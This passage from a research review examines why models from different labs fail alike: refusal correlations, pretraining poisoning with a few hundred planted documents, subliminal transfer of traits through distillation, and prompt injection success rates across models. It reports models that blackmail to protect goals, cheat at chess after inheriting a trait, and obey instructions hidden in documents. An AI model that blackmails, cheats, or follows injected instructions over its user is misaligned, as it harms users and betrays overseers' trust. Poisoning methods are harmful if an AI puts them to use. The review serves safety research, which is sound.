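The data recipe had a much larger effect on how often models failed overall, accounting for 49% of the variance in their average failure rates, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the post-training seed. These shares are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the recipe.

A training recipe can strongly affect a model's average failure rate without much changing the correlation between its failures and another model's, because the correlation doesn't depend on the averages. Suppose one model fails on 10%, 20% and 30% of its responses to three prompts, and another fails on 40%, 50% and 60%. The second model is much less safe, yet the correlation is 1 because its failure rate is 30 points higher on every prompt. A lab that switches to better data could therefore make its model fail less often while leaving it weakest on the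 same prompts as its rivals' models.

The recipe also has a small effect on the pattern of failure rates. Chang and colleagues tried to identify each model's recipe by comparing its failure rates with those of models from other runs. They were right for 24 of 50 models, or 48%, compared with the 4% expected from guessing. When they tried to identify a model's pretraining run from its twin's failure rates, they were right all 75 times.

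### Why unrelated models still fail alike

Pairs of models with different recipes and different runs still had a correlation of 0.779. The team also took the tenth of prompts on which one model failed most often and tested a second model on them. The second model failed 92% as often as the first if it came from a different recipe, 93% as often if it came from another run of the same recipe, and 99% as often if it was a twin.

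The correlation of 0.779 that Chang and colleagues found measures something different from the 0.26 that Gorbett and colleagues found between released models from different families. Chang and colleagues compared failure rates with the sampling noise removed, whereas an ordinary error correlation compares single right-or-wrong answers. Suppose two models each fail on half of all responses, and each model's failure rates have a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts. If those rates have a correlation of 0.779, their covariance is 0.779 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.07. The variance of a single success or failure is 0.25, so single responses would have an error correlation of only 0.07/0.25, or about 0.28.

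The experiment cannot show why unrelated models are so alike. All 150 are transformers of the same design, they all learned to refuse from the same examples, and their recipes contain much of the same kind of web text. Some prompts may also be hard for any model. As with released models, comparing pairs cannot reveal the effect of anything that all the models share.

One analysis suggests that general difficulty explains much of what unrelated models have in common, because they tend to fail on the same elements of a prompt. About a third of the prompts combined the same elements in different ways, which let the team estimate how much each element contributed to a model's failures. After they subtracted these contributions, the difference between twins and pairs that share only a recipe grew from 0.210 to 0.525. This result doesn't rule out inheritance, because the shared safety examples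 could have made some elements harder than others.

The finding that the recipe has a small effect also applies only to the 25 recipes in DataDecide. These differ in their sources, filtering and deduplication, but a corpus from a very different source might change the pattern more. The program that labelled the responses also missed many refusals. It estimated the average failure rate at 53%, which an audit lowered to 28%. Twins were still more alike under human labels for four of the models, by 0.156 compared with 0.203 under the program's labels, but the human figure has a wide interval of 0.036 to 0.294.

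Rival labs don't build on the same pretraining run, so their models are most like the pairs at the bottom of the table. If the result holds at larger sizes, many of the prompts that one lab's model fails on will also make another's fail, but the details will differ. Retraining on the same data with a new seed would leave most of the overlap in place.

### A few documents can cause the same failure

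The choice of recipe had little effect on the pattern of refusals, but a small number of documents can strongly affect one particular behavior. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, showed this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by mixing documents that taught a simple, low-stakes misbehavior into pretraining data. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, using three random seeds for each setting.

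At every size, 250 planted documents were enough to produce the misbehavior, and 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest models'. Two labs' models could therefore acquire the same weakness even if their training data had very little text in common, as long as the shared text included the few hundred documents that cause it.

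Models of different sizes, with different seeds, acquired the same fault from the same kind of document, which is direct evidence that shared text can cause shared failures. But little in the rest of the training data contradicted the planted documents, whereas for most falsehoods on the web, the training data also includes pages that correct them.

Anthropic notes that the study's pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviors. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the misbehavior survives realistic post-training, but they found that further training on clean text weakened a similar misbehavior.

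Later studies disagree about how much of a planted effect survives post-training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), the planted text favored one of two alternatives, which is closer to the case of a slanted claim. When this text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, a model with 65 million weights chose the favored alternative 73.9% of the time, up from 55.3%. About 40% of that effect remained after the model was trained to follow instructions, compared with less than 15% of the effect in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by contrast, reports that the behavior planted in its models survived post-training and grew stronger in larger models.

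Other factors matter besides the number of documents. According to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), a model's sensitivity to planted text depends on its size and on how far training has progressed. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that when a fine-tuning dataset has few planted examples, adding clean ones can weaken their effect. The figure of 250 therefore can't be used as a threshold for a frontier model.

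### Different architectures trained on the same text

If the transformer design caused many common weaknesses, models with other designs should fail on different inputs. Comparing released models is a poor test of this, because models with different designs usually have different training data too.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, avoided this problem by training three designs on the same text in the same order. The designs were a transformer, the state-space model Mamba, and RWKV, a recurrent network that carries a running summary from one token to the next. They trained six models of each design, each with a different random seed, and recorded the log probability each model gave to tens of thousands of words in ordinary sentences.

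After the first 80 of 4,000 training steps, these values had a correlation of at least 0.93 between models, whether they differed in seed or in design. Much of this agreement reflects the text itself. Any good model will give "time" a high probability after "once upon a". Across the models in the study, including transformers with up to 12 billion weights, three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variance in the values: how common a word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the sentence.

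The models also learned in a similar order. Their predictions first reflected the frequencies of single words and later those of longer phrases. This happened with two different training corpora, which is some evidence of convergence, though both corpora were mostly English.

Models whose values correlate highly over all words can still make different mistakes. At a correlation of 0.93, about 14% of the variance in one model's values is unrelated to the other's, and many of the failures could fall in that 14%. The three designs also had only 130 to 169 million weights each, too few for most of the tasks used to compare frontier models.

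*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* examines three larger models from Nvidia, each with about 8 billion weights: a transformer, a model that uses only Mamba-2 layers, and a hybrid of the two. Nvidia reports the same training data and tokenizer for all three. The gap in prediction penalty between the transformer and each of the other models was smaller on long repeated passages than on single repeated tokens. Design is therefore linked to which text a model predicts well, although the analysis does not establish that design alone caused the difference. Researchers could use the same three models to test whether changing the design makes wrong answers less alike.

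### An older model that errs differently

The newer models in this comparison are all decoders, but RoBERTa, released in 2019, is a transformer encoder. It processes a whole text at once and uses the words on both sides of each token.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, compared RoBERTa with five decoder setups on several classification tasks. They measured error overlap by dividing the number of texts that two models both misclassified by the number that at least one misclassified. If two models each misclassify 20 texts, 10 of them in common, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33.

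| | Incivility in politicians' tweets | Threats |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between decoders | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Overlap between RoBERTa and decoders | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Overlap if errors were independent | 0.13 | 0.12 |

All five decoders misclassified the same 298 tweets, and RoBERTa got 182 of these right. RoBERTa was less useful where the categories were vague. On the threat task, it correctly classified only one of the 44 texts in the "unclear" category that all the decoders had missed.

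Some of the five setups for the tweets used the same model with different prompts, which would increase the overlap between decoders. Sharing a model can't explain the result for threats, where the five setups used five different models and the overlap was even higher.

A more serious problem is that RoBERTa differs from the decoders in more than architecture. It trained on labelled examples from each task, so it could learn how the human coders separated the categories. The decoders had only instructions and, in some setups, a few examples. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera suggest that the decoders separate categories in similar ways because they have similar training data and methods, while RoBERTa depends more on the labels. A fairer test of architecture would be to train one of the decoders on the same labels and check whether its errors became more like RoBERTa's.

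### Do different networks form similar internal representations?

Models might also share weaknesses because they represent the world in similar ways. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes internally for an input. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a single statistical model of reality, even if some networks train on text and others on images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. If it is correct, some similarity between labs' models would arise without any shared source.

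Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the 10 others that an image model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, and calculated the share of the two sets of neighbors that matched:

alignment = average of (neighbors in common / 10)

Unrelated models would have an alignment of about 0.01. One typical pair, the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, had an alignment of 0.135, so they agreed on between one and two of the 10 neighbors. Their agreement can't come from shared training text, because DINOv2 learned from images without captions. Better language models tended to align more closely with image models.

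Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the evidence for the hypothesis came from how researchers measured similarity. Some measures give higher scores to networks that represent each input with a longer list of numbers, even when the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favors networks with more layers. To correct for both effects, the team shuffled the image-caption pairs so that captions no longer matched their images, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced.

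After this correction, measures that compare the whole arrangement of items no longer showed a clear trend. The correlation between one such measure and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the nearest-neighbor measure stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbors, but not on the distances between them.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even the agreement on neighbors is coarse. In a collection of only 1,024 images, a picture of a car may have few other cars near it, so both models pick those. When the team expanded the collection to 15 million items, the image model could find cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model found captions about the same make of car. The alignment between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which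 is still far above chance. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of input remained about as similar as before. The team also found that newer and stronger language models no longer increased alignment much.

The latest reply, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), disputes what Gröger and colleagues concluded about neighbors. It points out that the earlier measures of overall arrangement depended on distances, whereas the nearest-neighbor measure did not. The researchers therefore built an overall measure that ignores distances. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that connects all the items, then counted how many links two models shared. The count generally rose with the models' ability. When the researchers also required the links to have similar lengths, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

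The critics agree that image and language models share some structure, but they disagree about how detailed it is. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that the measured alignment may partly reflect chance or spurious correlations. It calls for more evidence before treating the alignment as a shared picture of reality.

Detailed agreement between two models' representations could lead to matching errors. For example, if two models represent Sydney and Canberra in very similar ways, both may be more likely to name Sydney as Australia's capital. Broader agreement, such as grouping cars with other cars, gives them no particular reason to share an error like the wrong date for a battle. Language models from different labs could agree in detail, but this could come from the web text they share as well as from convergence.

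These studies compared models' representations rather than their mistakes, and similarity in one does not guarantee similarity in the other. Koepke and colleagues cite earlier work in which models behaved alike although their internal representations differed. Researchers could test for a link by taking pairs of equally accurate models and checking whether the pairs with more similar representations also choose the same wrong answers more often.

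## Experiments that train one model on another's output

A student model can pick up its teacher's weaknesses by copying what the teacher's text contains, such as a wrong answer, an opinion or a habit of style. It can also acquire traits that the text doesn't mention. This second kind of transfer works best when both models start from the same base model, but rival labs usually pretrain their own.

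### Planting an error in the teacher

To show that a student copied an error, researchers have to rule out that it would have made the error anyway. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this by planting an error that the students almost never made. The task was to score eight items and return the scores as a list, and the error was to stop after the seventh item. The students did this in at most one of 808 outputs. Each teacher was trained on examples in which a fifth of the lists had the error, and the teachers then made it in about 20% of their outputs.

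They trained the students in three ways. One was to train on text the teacher had written, which is the only option for a lab that buys a rival's responses. The other two were forms of on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. If t and s are the probabilities that teacher and student give to a token, the two forms reduce different sums over all possible tokens:

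forward KL = Σ t log(t/s)

reverse KL = Σ s log(s/t)

The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the student's error rate.

| Student and teacher | Teacher's error rate | Teacher's text | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | 19.4% | +19.8 | +13.4 | under 0.05 |
| Llama 3B and 8B | 21.8% | +19.2 | +19.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B and 9B | 22.0% | +20.5 | +19.7 | under 0.05 |
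| Olmo 3 7B and 32B | 20.8% | +20.0 | +23.4 | 0 |

Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so a choice the student rarely makes has little effect on training. If the teacher stops early 20% of the time and the student does so 0.07% of the time, forward KL pushes the student toward this error about 50 times as strongly as reverse KL does. When Li and colleagues enlarged the reverse-KL update to match the forward-KL update at that decision, the students learned the error.

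Reverse KL delays such errors more than it prevents them. In runs five times as long, three of eight Qwen3 students acquired the error. Qwen3 students that already made the error in as few as 0.11% of their outputs reached at least half the teacher's rate within the original training time.

Each teacher and student came from the same model family, so the experiment doesn't directly test copying between rival models. But the error was visible in the teacher's text, so a student from another family could presumably learn it from the same examples.

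### Copied errors and better accuracy

Distillation usually makes a student more accurate, which complicates comparing its errors with the teacher's. Suppose a teacher misses 100 of 1,000 questions. Before distillation, the student misses 300, including 70 that the teacher also misses. Afterwards it misses 200, including the same 70. The share of its errors that the teacher also makes has risen from 23% to 35%, although it has copied no errors. The right comparison is with an equally accurate student that learned without the teacher.

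In particle physics, *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compares small networks distilled from a large teacher network with small networks trained without a teacher. The networks classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. The distilled networks picked up mistakes specific to their own teacher, though distillation removed many more mistakes than it added. On some jets, the networks trained without a teacher did better than the teacher, and distillation pulled the distilled networks toward the teacher's mistakes on those jets. Two distilled networks with different designs made almost the same predictions after learning from the same teacher.

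That last result resembles the case of several labs training on Claude, but these students learned from the teacher's probabilities on a narrow task. There appears to be no equivalent test of language models that separates copied errors from the effect of higher accuracy.

### Traits that pass between model families

*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) tested whether unwanted behavior passes between models from different companies. In each experiment, a teacher model answered 20,000 prompts of the kind used in Olmo 3's post-training, and a student model trained on the answers.

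In one experiment, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B was trained on the output of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. Before training, Llama denied about 1% of the documented facts in a test about subjects that China censors, such as the Tiananmen Square crackdown, while Qwen denied about 44%. Conmy ran a classifier over the training data to remove everything sensitive about China, and it flagged only 4 of the 20,000 examples. After training on the rest, Llama denied about 35% of the facts.

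Another experiment used a scenario in which a model can blackmail an employee to protect its goal. Google's Gemma 4 31B chose blackmail nearly every time. After Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super was trained on Gemma's answers to ordinary prompts, its blackmail rate rose from about 5% to 26%. The same method failed to pass the behavior on to a Qwen base model, which blackmailed in at most 1% of trials.

In these experiments, deleting the examples most closely related to a trait had little effect, but replacing their answers had a much larger one. Nemotron's blackmail rate stayed at 26% when Conmy deleted the roughly 4% of prompts that asked for role-play, but fell to 8.7% when another model answered those prompts instead. In the China experiment, adding 660 relevant questions with honest answers from Gemma 3 cut the denials to about 5%, while adding the same questions with Qwen's answers raised them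 to 48%. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* also reports that filtering post-training data works surprisingly poorly. The traits it studied include blackmail and negative emotion in Gemini.

A trait can survive filtering if the remaining text contains clues that the filter misses. Draganov and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher to favor the United Kingdom while answering everyday requests, then used a language model to remove every answer in which it found even a subtle sign of that preference. Students from other model families still acquired it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which people and language models could often identify the preference by reading the filtered answers. Mentions of rain or fish and chips may be enough to pass on the preference when thousands of answers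 contain similar hints.

The bias still passes through the visible content of the answers, even though someone reading a single answer might not notice it. This probably explains at least part of what Conmy found, since the ordinary prompts included general political subjects that could carry Qwen's slant. A lab that trains on a rival's outputs could therefore acquire the rival's bias on a subject it never asked about.

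### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered the hidden route and named it subliminal learning. Their best-known experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love an animal, such as cats, and to think about it all the time.
2. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. They discard any response that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
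4. They train a student, which is a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining sequences. The student never receives the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student in many different ways to name its favorite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favorite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and a teacher that favored wolves. Under the model's default instructions, the share of the student's answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. The effect did not appear for some animals, such as dolphins.

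Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in Qwen. It disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models, for example, when a Qwen model trained on numbers from GPT-4.1.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this pattern. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate it in terms of small changes to the weights. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and a small change Δ gives the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs used for training respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step toward the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by

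Δ_student = η JᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together weight by weight and adding up the results gives

Δ · Δ_student = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and it moves partly in the same direction whenever that change affected the outputs. If the teacher acquired its trait through a small gradient step that reduced some penalty, then to a first approximation the student's step also reduces that penalty or leaves it the same. This holds even if the training prompts are unrelated to the trait.

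A model with only two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Suppose its number output is a + b and its liking for owls is a. Training the teacher to like owls raises a by 0.1, which also raises the teacher's number output by 0.1. A student with the same starting weights then trains to match that number. Both weights affect the number equally, so each rises by 0.05, and so does the student's liking for owls. In a different model, the liking for owls might depend on a third weight that has no effect on numbers, so training it to match the same number would leave that liking unchanged.

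*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also concludes that a preference passes only to a student with the same internal structure as the teacher. It treats the teacher as an almost random network that turns the preference into arbitrary patterns of numbers, which a student with a different structure can't trace back to the preference.

The theorem covers a single small step, whereas real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested longer training on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The student started with the teacher's original weights and learned to match three spare outputs of the teacher on images of random noise. Although it had not trained on any digits, it classified 55% of them correctly on average, compared with 10% by chance. Only a very small component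 of the updates pointed toward better digit classification, but when the researchers removed it, accuracy fell to 10%.

Zhang and Chen found that transfer in small networks weakened when the teacher had moved far from the starting weights it shared with the student. The theorem also assumes that the trait comes from a change in the teacher's weights, but in many experiments it comes from an instruction instead.

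### Teachers and students with different base models

Newer results weaken the rule that teacher and student must share a base model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used two sets of small models, Pythia with 160 million weights and OLMo with a billion, whose pretraining differed in known ways. They trained students on numbers generated by a teacher with a favorite animal, and control students on numbers generated by a teacher without one. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median increase among those students.

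| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Neither (both Pythia) | 19% | 0.8 |
| The same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Neither starting weights nor corpus (both OLMo) | 37% | 2.5 |
| One model is Pythia and the other OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

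Transfer between different base models is possible but much weaker. In Pythia, the strongest cases often came after the students had trained for so long that they became worse at predicting ordinary text. Most of the effect also disappeared when models began pretraining with the same weights but saw their data in a different order. Chang and colleagues similarly found that models from one pretraining run were far more alike in their refusals than models that shared only a seed.

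Tang and colleagues also found that part of the signal can be as simple as how often the teacher uses each number. They replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn independently at the same frequencies. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of one model in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger models had found that shuffling the numbers between responses removed most of the effect.

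When student models trained on the teacher's probabilities instead of sampled numbers, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Some of that signal was visible because the teacher's output included probabilities for animal names. After Tang and colleagues removed those names, almost none of the preference passed from the Pythia model with 160 million weights to the one with 410 million.

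Experiments on larger models have found little or no transfer between different base models. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then had it answer unrelated requests. Training on those answers raised the letter-counting score of a student built on the same Qwen model from 27.3% to 59.8%. An Nvidia Nemotron student trained on the same answers scored 9.5%, no better than before, although it reached 80.9% when the researchers trained it directly on letter counting.

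### Disagreements about the mechanism

The first dispute concerns low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to fine-tune a model. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

LoRA's rank r limits how many independent directions the weight change can have, and α sets its size. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights, so they called subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA. Transfer also weakened when they removed the default instructions, with one student naming wolves 12.9% of the time instead of 50.4%.

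Feng and colleagues traced the pattern across ranks to the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The earlier experiments had used the same one for every rank. With a learning rate suited to each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But with 500,000 sequences, full training also transferred the preference strongly. Tang and colleagues observed transfer under full training in Pythia too. The effect therefore doesn't require LoRA, but it appears with less data when LoRA is used.

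Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the teacher mostly passes the student a single direction in its activations, the numbers a model computes internally for each token. They measured how an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations on average. Adding this shift, called a steering vector, to the activations of a model without the instruction also makes that model favor cats. As the student trained on number sequences the teacher generated, its activations moved in nearly the same direction.

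Two interventions support this account. When Blank and colleagues removed the steering vector from the teacher while it generated numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. When they undid the student's shift after training, more than half of the trait disappeared. The trait also didn't transfer for animals whose vectors had no effect on the model, such as raccoons and giraffes. The account would also explain why the teacher and student must share a base model, because different models represent the same animal with different directions.

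A single steering vector doesn't seem to explain everything that can transfer. Dubiński and colleagues optimized one for letter counting, and the model steered with it reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for the subliminal student. On counts higher than any in the teacher's training, the student was right 11.1% of the time and the steered model was never right. They also trained a teacher to answer in French only when a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on that teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with such names and on none of the others.

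Some of these results depended on information that a rival's text doesn't provide. The French rule, for example, transferred best when students trained on the teacher's probabilities. A student that saw only the sampled numbers needed 50 times as many sequences and reached at most 17.0%. All the students remained well below their teachers.

A student model can pick up traits related to the teacher's as well as the teacher's own. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave each teacher a preference for one of 30 colors, animals or cities and measured how much the student's probability for each of the 30 increased. A teacher with a preference for emerald could increase the student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait increased more than the teacher's.

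This broader effect is consistent with the steering explanation. The teacher's steering vector partly predicted which related traits would increase, with correlations from 0.35 for trees to 0.80 for colors when students trained on sampled numbers. A single direction may encode several related preferences, while skills and conditional rules need a more complicated change.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) showed that a trait can be present in the data even when a student fails to learn it. Their method searches for an instruction that would make a model likely to produce the dataset. In the standard number experiment, 18 of 20 recovered instructions named the right animal. The method also worked on some datasets that had no effect on the student under ordinary training. Data that is harmless in one training setup therefore may not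 be harmless in another.

### Which route matters between labs

Subliminal learning is mainly a risk for models built on the same base. A Qwen3 model fine-tuned on text from another version of Qwen3 could pick up traits that no reader would find in the text. The same could happen when a lab uses one of its models to train the next. These traits can matter for safety. Dubiński and colleagues steered one copy of a model to cheat at computer chess, then trained other copies on numbers it generated. The trained copies tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training.

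When a lab pretrains its own base model and then trains it on a rival's output, the model must acquire most of what it copies from content visible in the text. This applies to the Chinese labs accused of training on Claude, if they used its responses to train models they had pretrained themselves. Such a model could pick up plain mistakes, or a slant that is only faintly present in each of thousands of answers. It would be much less likely to pick up a trait that left no meaningful trace in the text.

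Feng and colleagues found that more distinct examples strengthened transfer between models with the same base, so the scale of the alleged campaigns may matter. Anthropic attributes more than 100 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, and no published experiment has tested whether that much text could carry a hidden trait between large models with different bases.

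## Four weaknesses found in models from many labs

In most of the distillation experiments, researchers gave the teacher model an error or trait they had chosen. Four other weaknesses, which researchers did not introduce deliberately, appear in released models from many labs. The models obey instructions hidden in documents, name software packages that don't exist, repeat falsehoods from the web and agree with users too readily.

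### Obeying instructions hidden in documents

An AI agent reads emails, web pages and files while it works for a user. If one of these contains an instruction, the agent may follow it instead of the user's request. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the cause in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database handles commands and data differently, so developers can make sure it never runs data as a command. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any document it has to read as one stream of tokens, and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark which part is the document and train the model to ignore instructions there, but this only makes the model less likely to follow them. David C therefore thinks nobody may ever eliminate the problem.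 OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) also describes a full solution as unlikely, and compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the broadest test so far, a public competition with 464 participants. They made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models from nine companies. Every model failed on some attempts, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants knew more about each task than a real attacker usually would, so these rates don't show how often attacks succeed in practice.

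The models also failed on the same inputs. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. This suggests that the models share a weakness but differ in how well they resist attacks that exploit it. If each model had its own unrelated flaws, attacks would rarely transfer in either direction. Some attacks may have transferred because participants adapted what had worked on one model for use on another.

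General ability explains little of the difference in how often attacks succeed against different models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training matter more. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that models from the same provider had similar vulnerabilities in an earlier competition, which also points to training.

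Anthropic published newer figures in July 2026, reported in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna. In a separate test of browser agents, all attacks on Opus 5 failed across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder. That test used Anthropic's own software, so protections outside the model may have contributed. Companies' own results are hard to compare because the companies use different tests. A comparison by VentureBeat lists no published prompt injection test for Google's Gemini 3 models.

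Opus 5 comes closest to avoiding prompt injection, but it still predicts tokens from a single stream, as other language models do. That shared design makes prompt injection possible, but it can't explain why attacks succeed about 20 times as often on GPT-5.6 Luna as on Opus 5. Much of that difference probably comes from post-training. For instance, OpenAI trains a model to find new attacks on its browser agent, then trains the agent to resist them. Replacing the transformer probably wouldn't remove the weakness, because alternatives such as Mamba also process instructions and documents as one sequence.

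Any system that takes instructions in ordinary language may be open to some deception, as people are. But the large differences between models show that many of the current failures are avoidable.

### Inventing software packages

Most programs use packages of ready-made code, which programmers download by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models that write code sometimes name a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can then publish a malicious package under that name and wait for someone to install it.

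Spracklen and colleagues measured how often 16 models from 2023 and 2024 invented package names when writing code. Across 576,000 code samples, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and open models invented 21.7%. Of the 205,474 different invented names, 81% were each produced by only one model.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models from four companies and checked the names against the live registries.

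| Model | Company | Share of package mentions that were invented |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenAI | 5.0% |

The five models invented 2,282 different names between them, and all five invented 104 of these (4.6%). Another 128 names came from exactly four of the models. For each pair of models, Churilov divided the number of names that both invented by the number that at least one invented. The average was 22%. Since there are so many possible names, this much overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence.

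The 22% figure may also understate how alike the models are, because Churilov collected only one response per prompt. A name that a model would have invented on a second attempt doesn't count. Even two runs of the same model would not match completely, and without knowing how much they overlap, it is hard to judge whether 22% is high or low.

Churilov suggests two reasons for the overlap. Models from several labs may have learned the same informal package names from the same tutorials and forum posts. Or the models may apply a naming convention too widely. For example, the JavaScript framework Ember includes parts such as "@ember/service", which look like separate packages but come only with the main one. A model that has learned how npm names usually work might try to install them separately.

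The pairwise results don't show which explanation is right. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the most invented names in common, at 34%. That overlap could come from DeepSeek training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI has accused it of collecting, or from both models training on similar public code. Churilov draws no conclusion about data sharing. The two Anthropic models had only 18% in common, nearly the lowest of any pair, so coming from the same company did not make them invent the same names.

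Researchers could search open corpora for the 104 names to investigate why the models share them. If people had already used a name as though it were a real package, the models could have learned the mistake from them. It would be more likely that the models converged on a naming pattern if the name was absent from the web text available before training.

Some of the apparent overlap came from faulty grading. Earlier versions of the study reported 127 names common to all five models. Churilov later found that 26 of these names came from correct code that used a real package whose module has a different name from the package.

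Package names are arbitrary, so a model can't work out by reasoning whether one exists. A model that answers from memory has to remember the name, guess or admit that it isn't sure. This may be why the lowest rate has hardly changed, from 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo in the older study to 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in the newer one. All 21 models in the two studies had the problem. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) extends the tests to Rust.

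An agent could avoid most of these errors by looking up each name in the registry, but the lookup would show a package as real once someone had registered its name. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 names had been registered, at least one of them with malware.

### Repeating falsehoods seeded on the web

Governments and propagandists publish false stories on many websites, partly in the hope that chatbots will repeat them. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests chatbots on such claims. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026.

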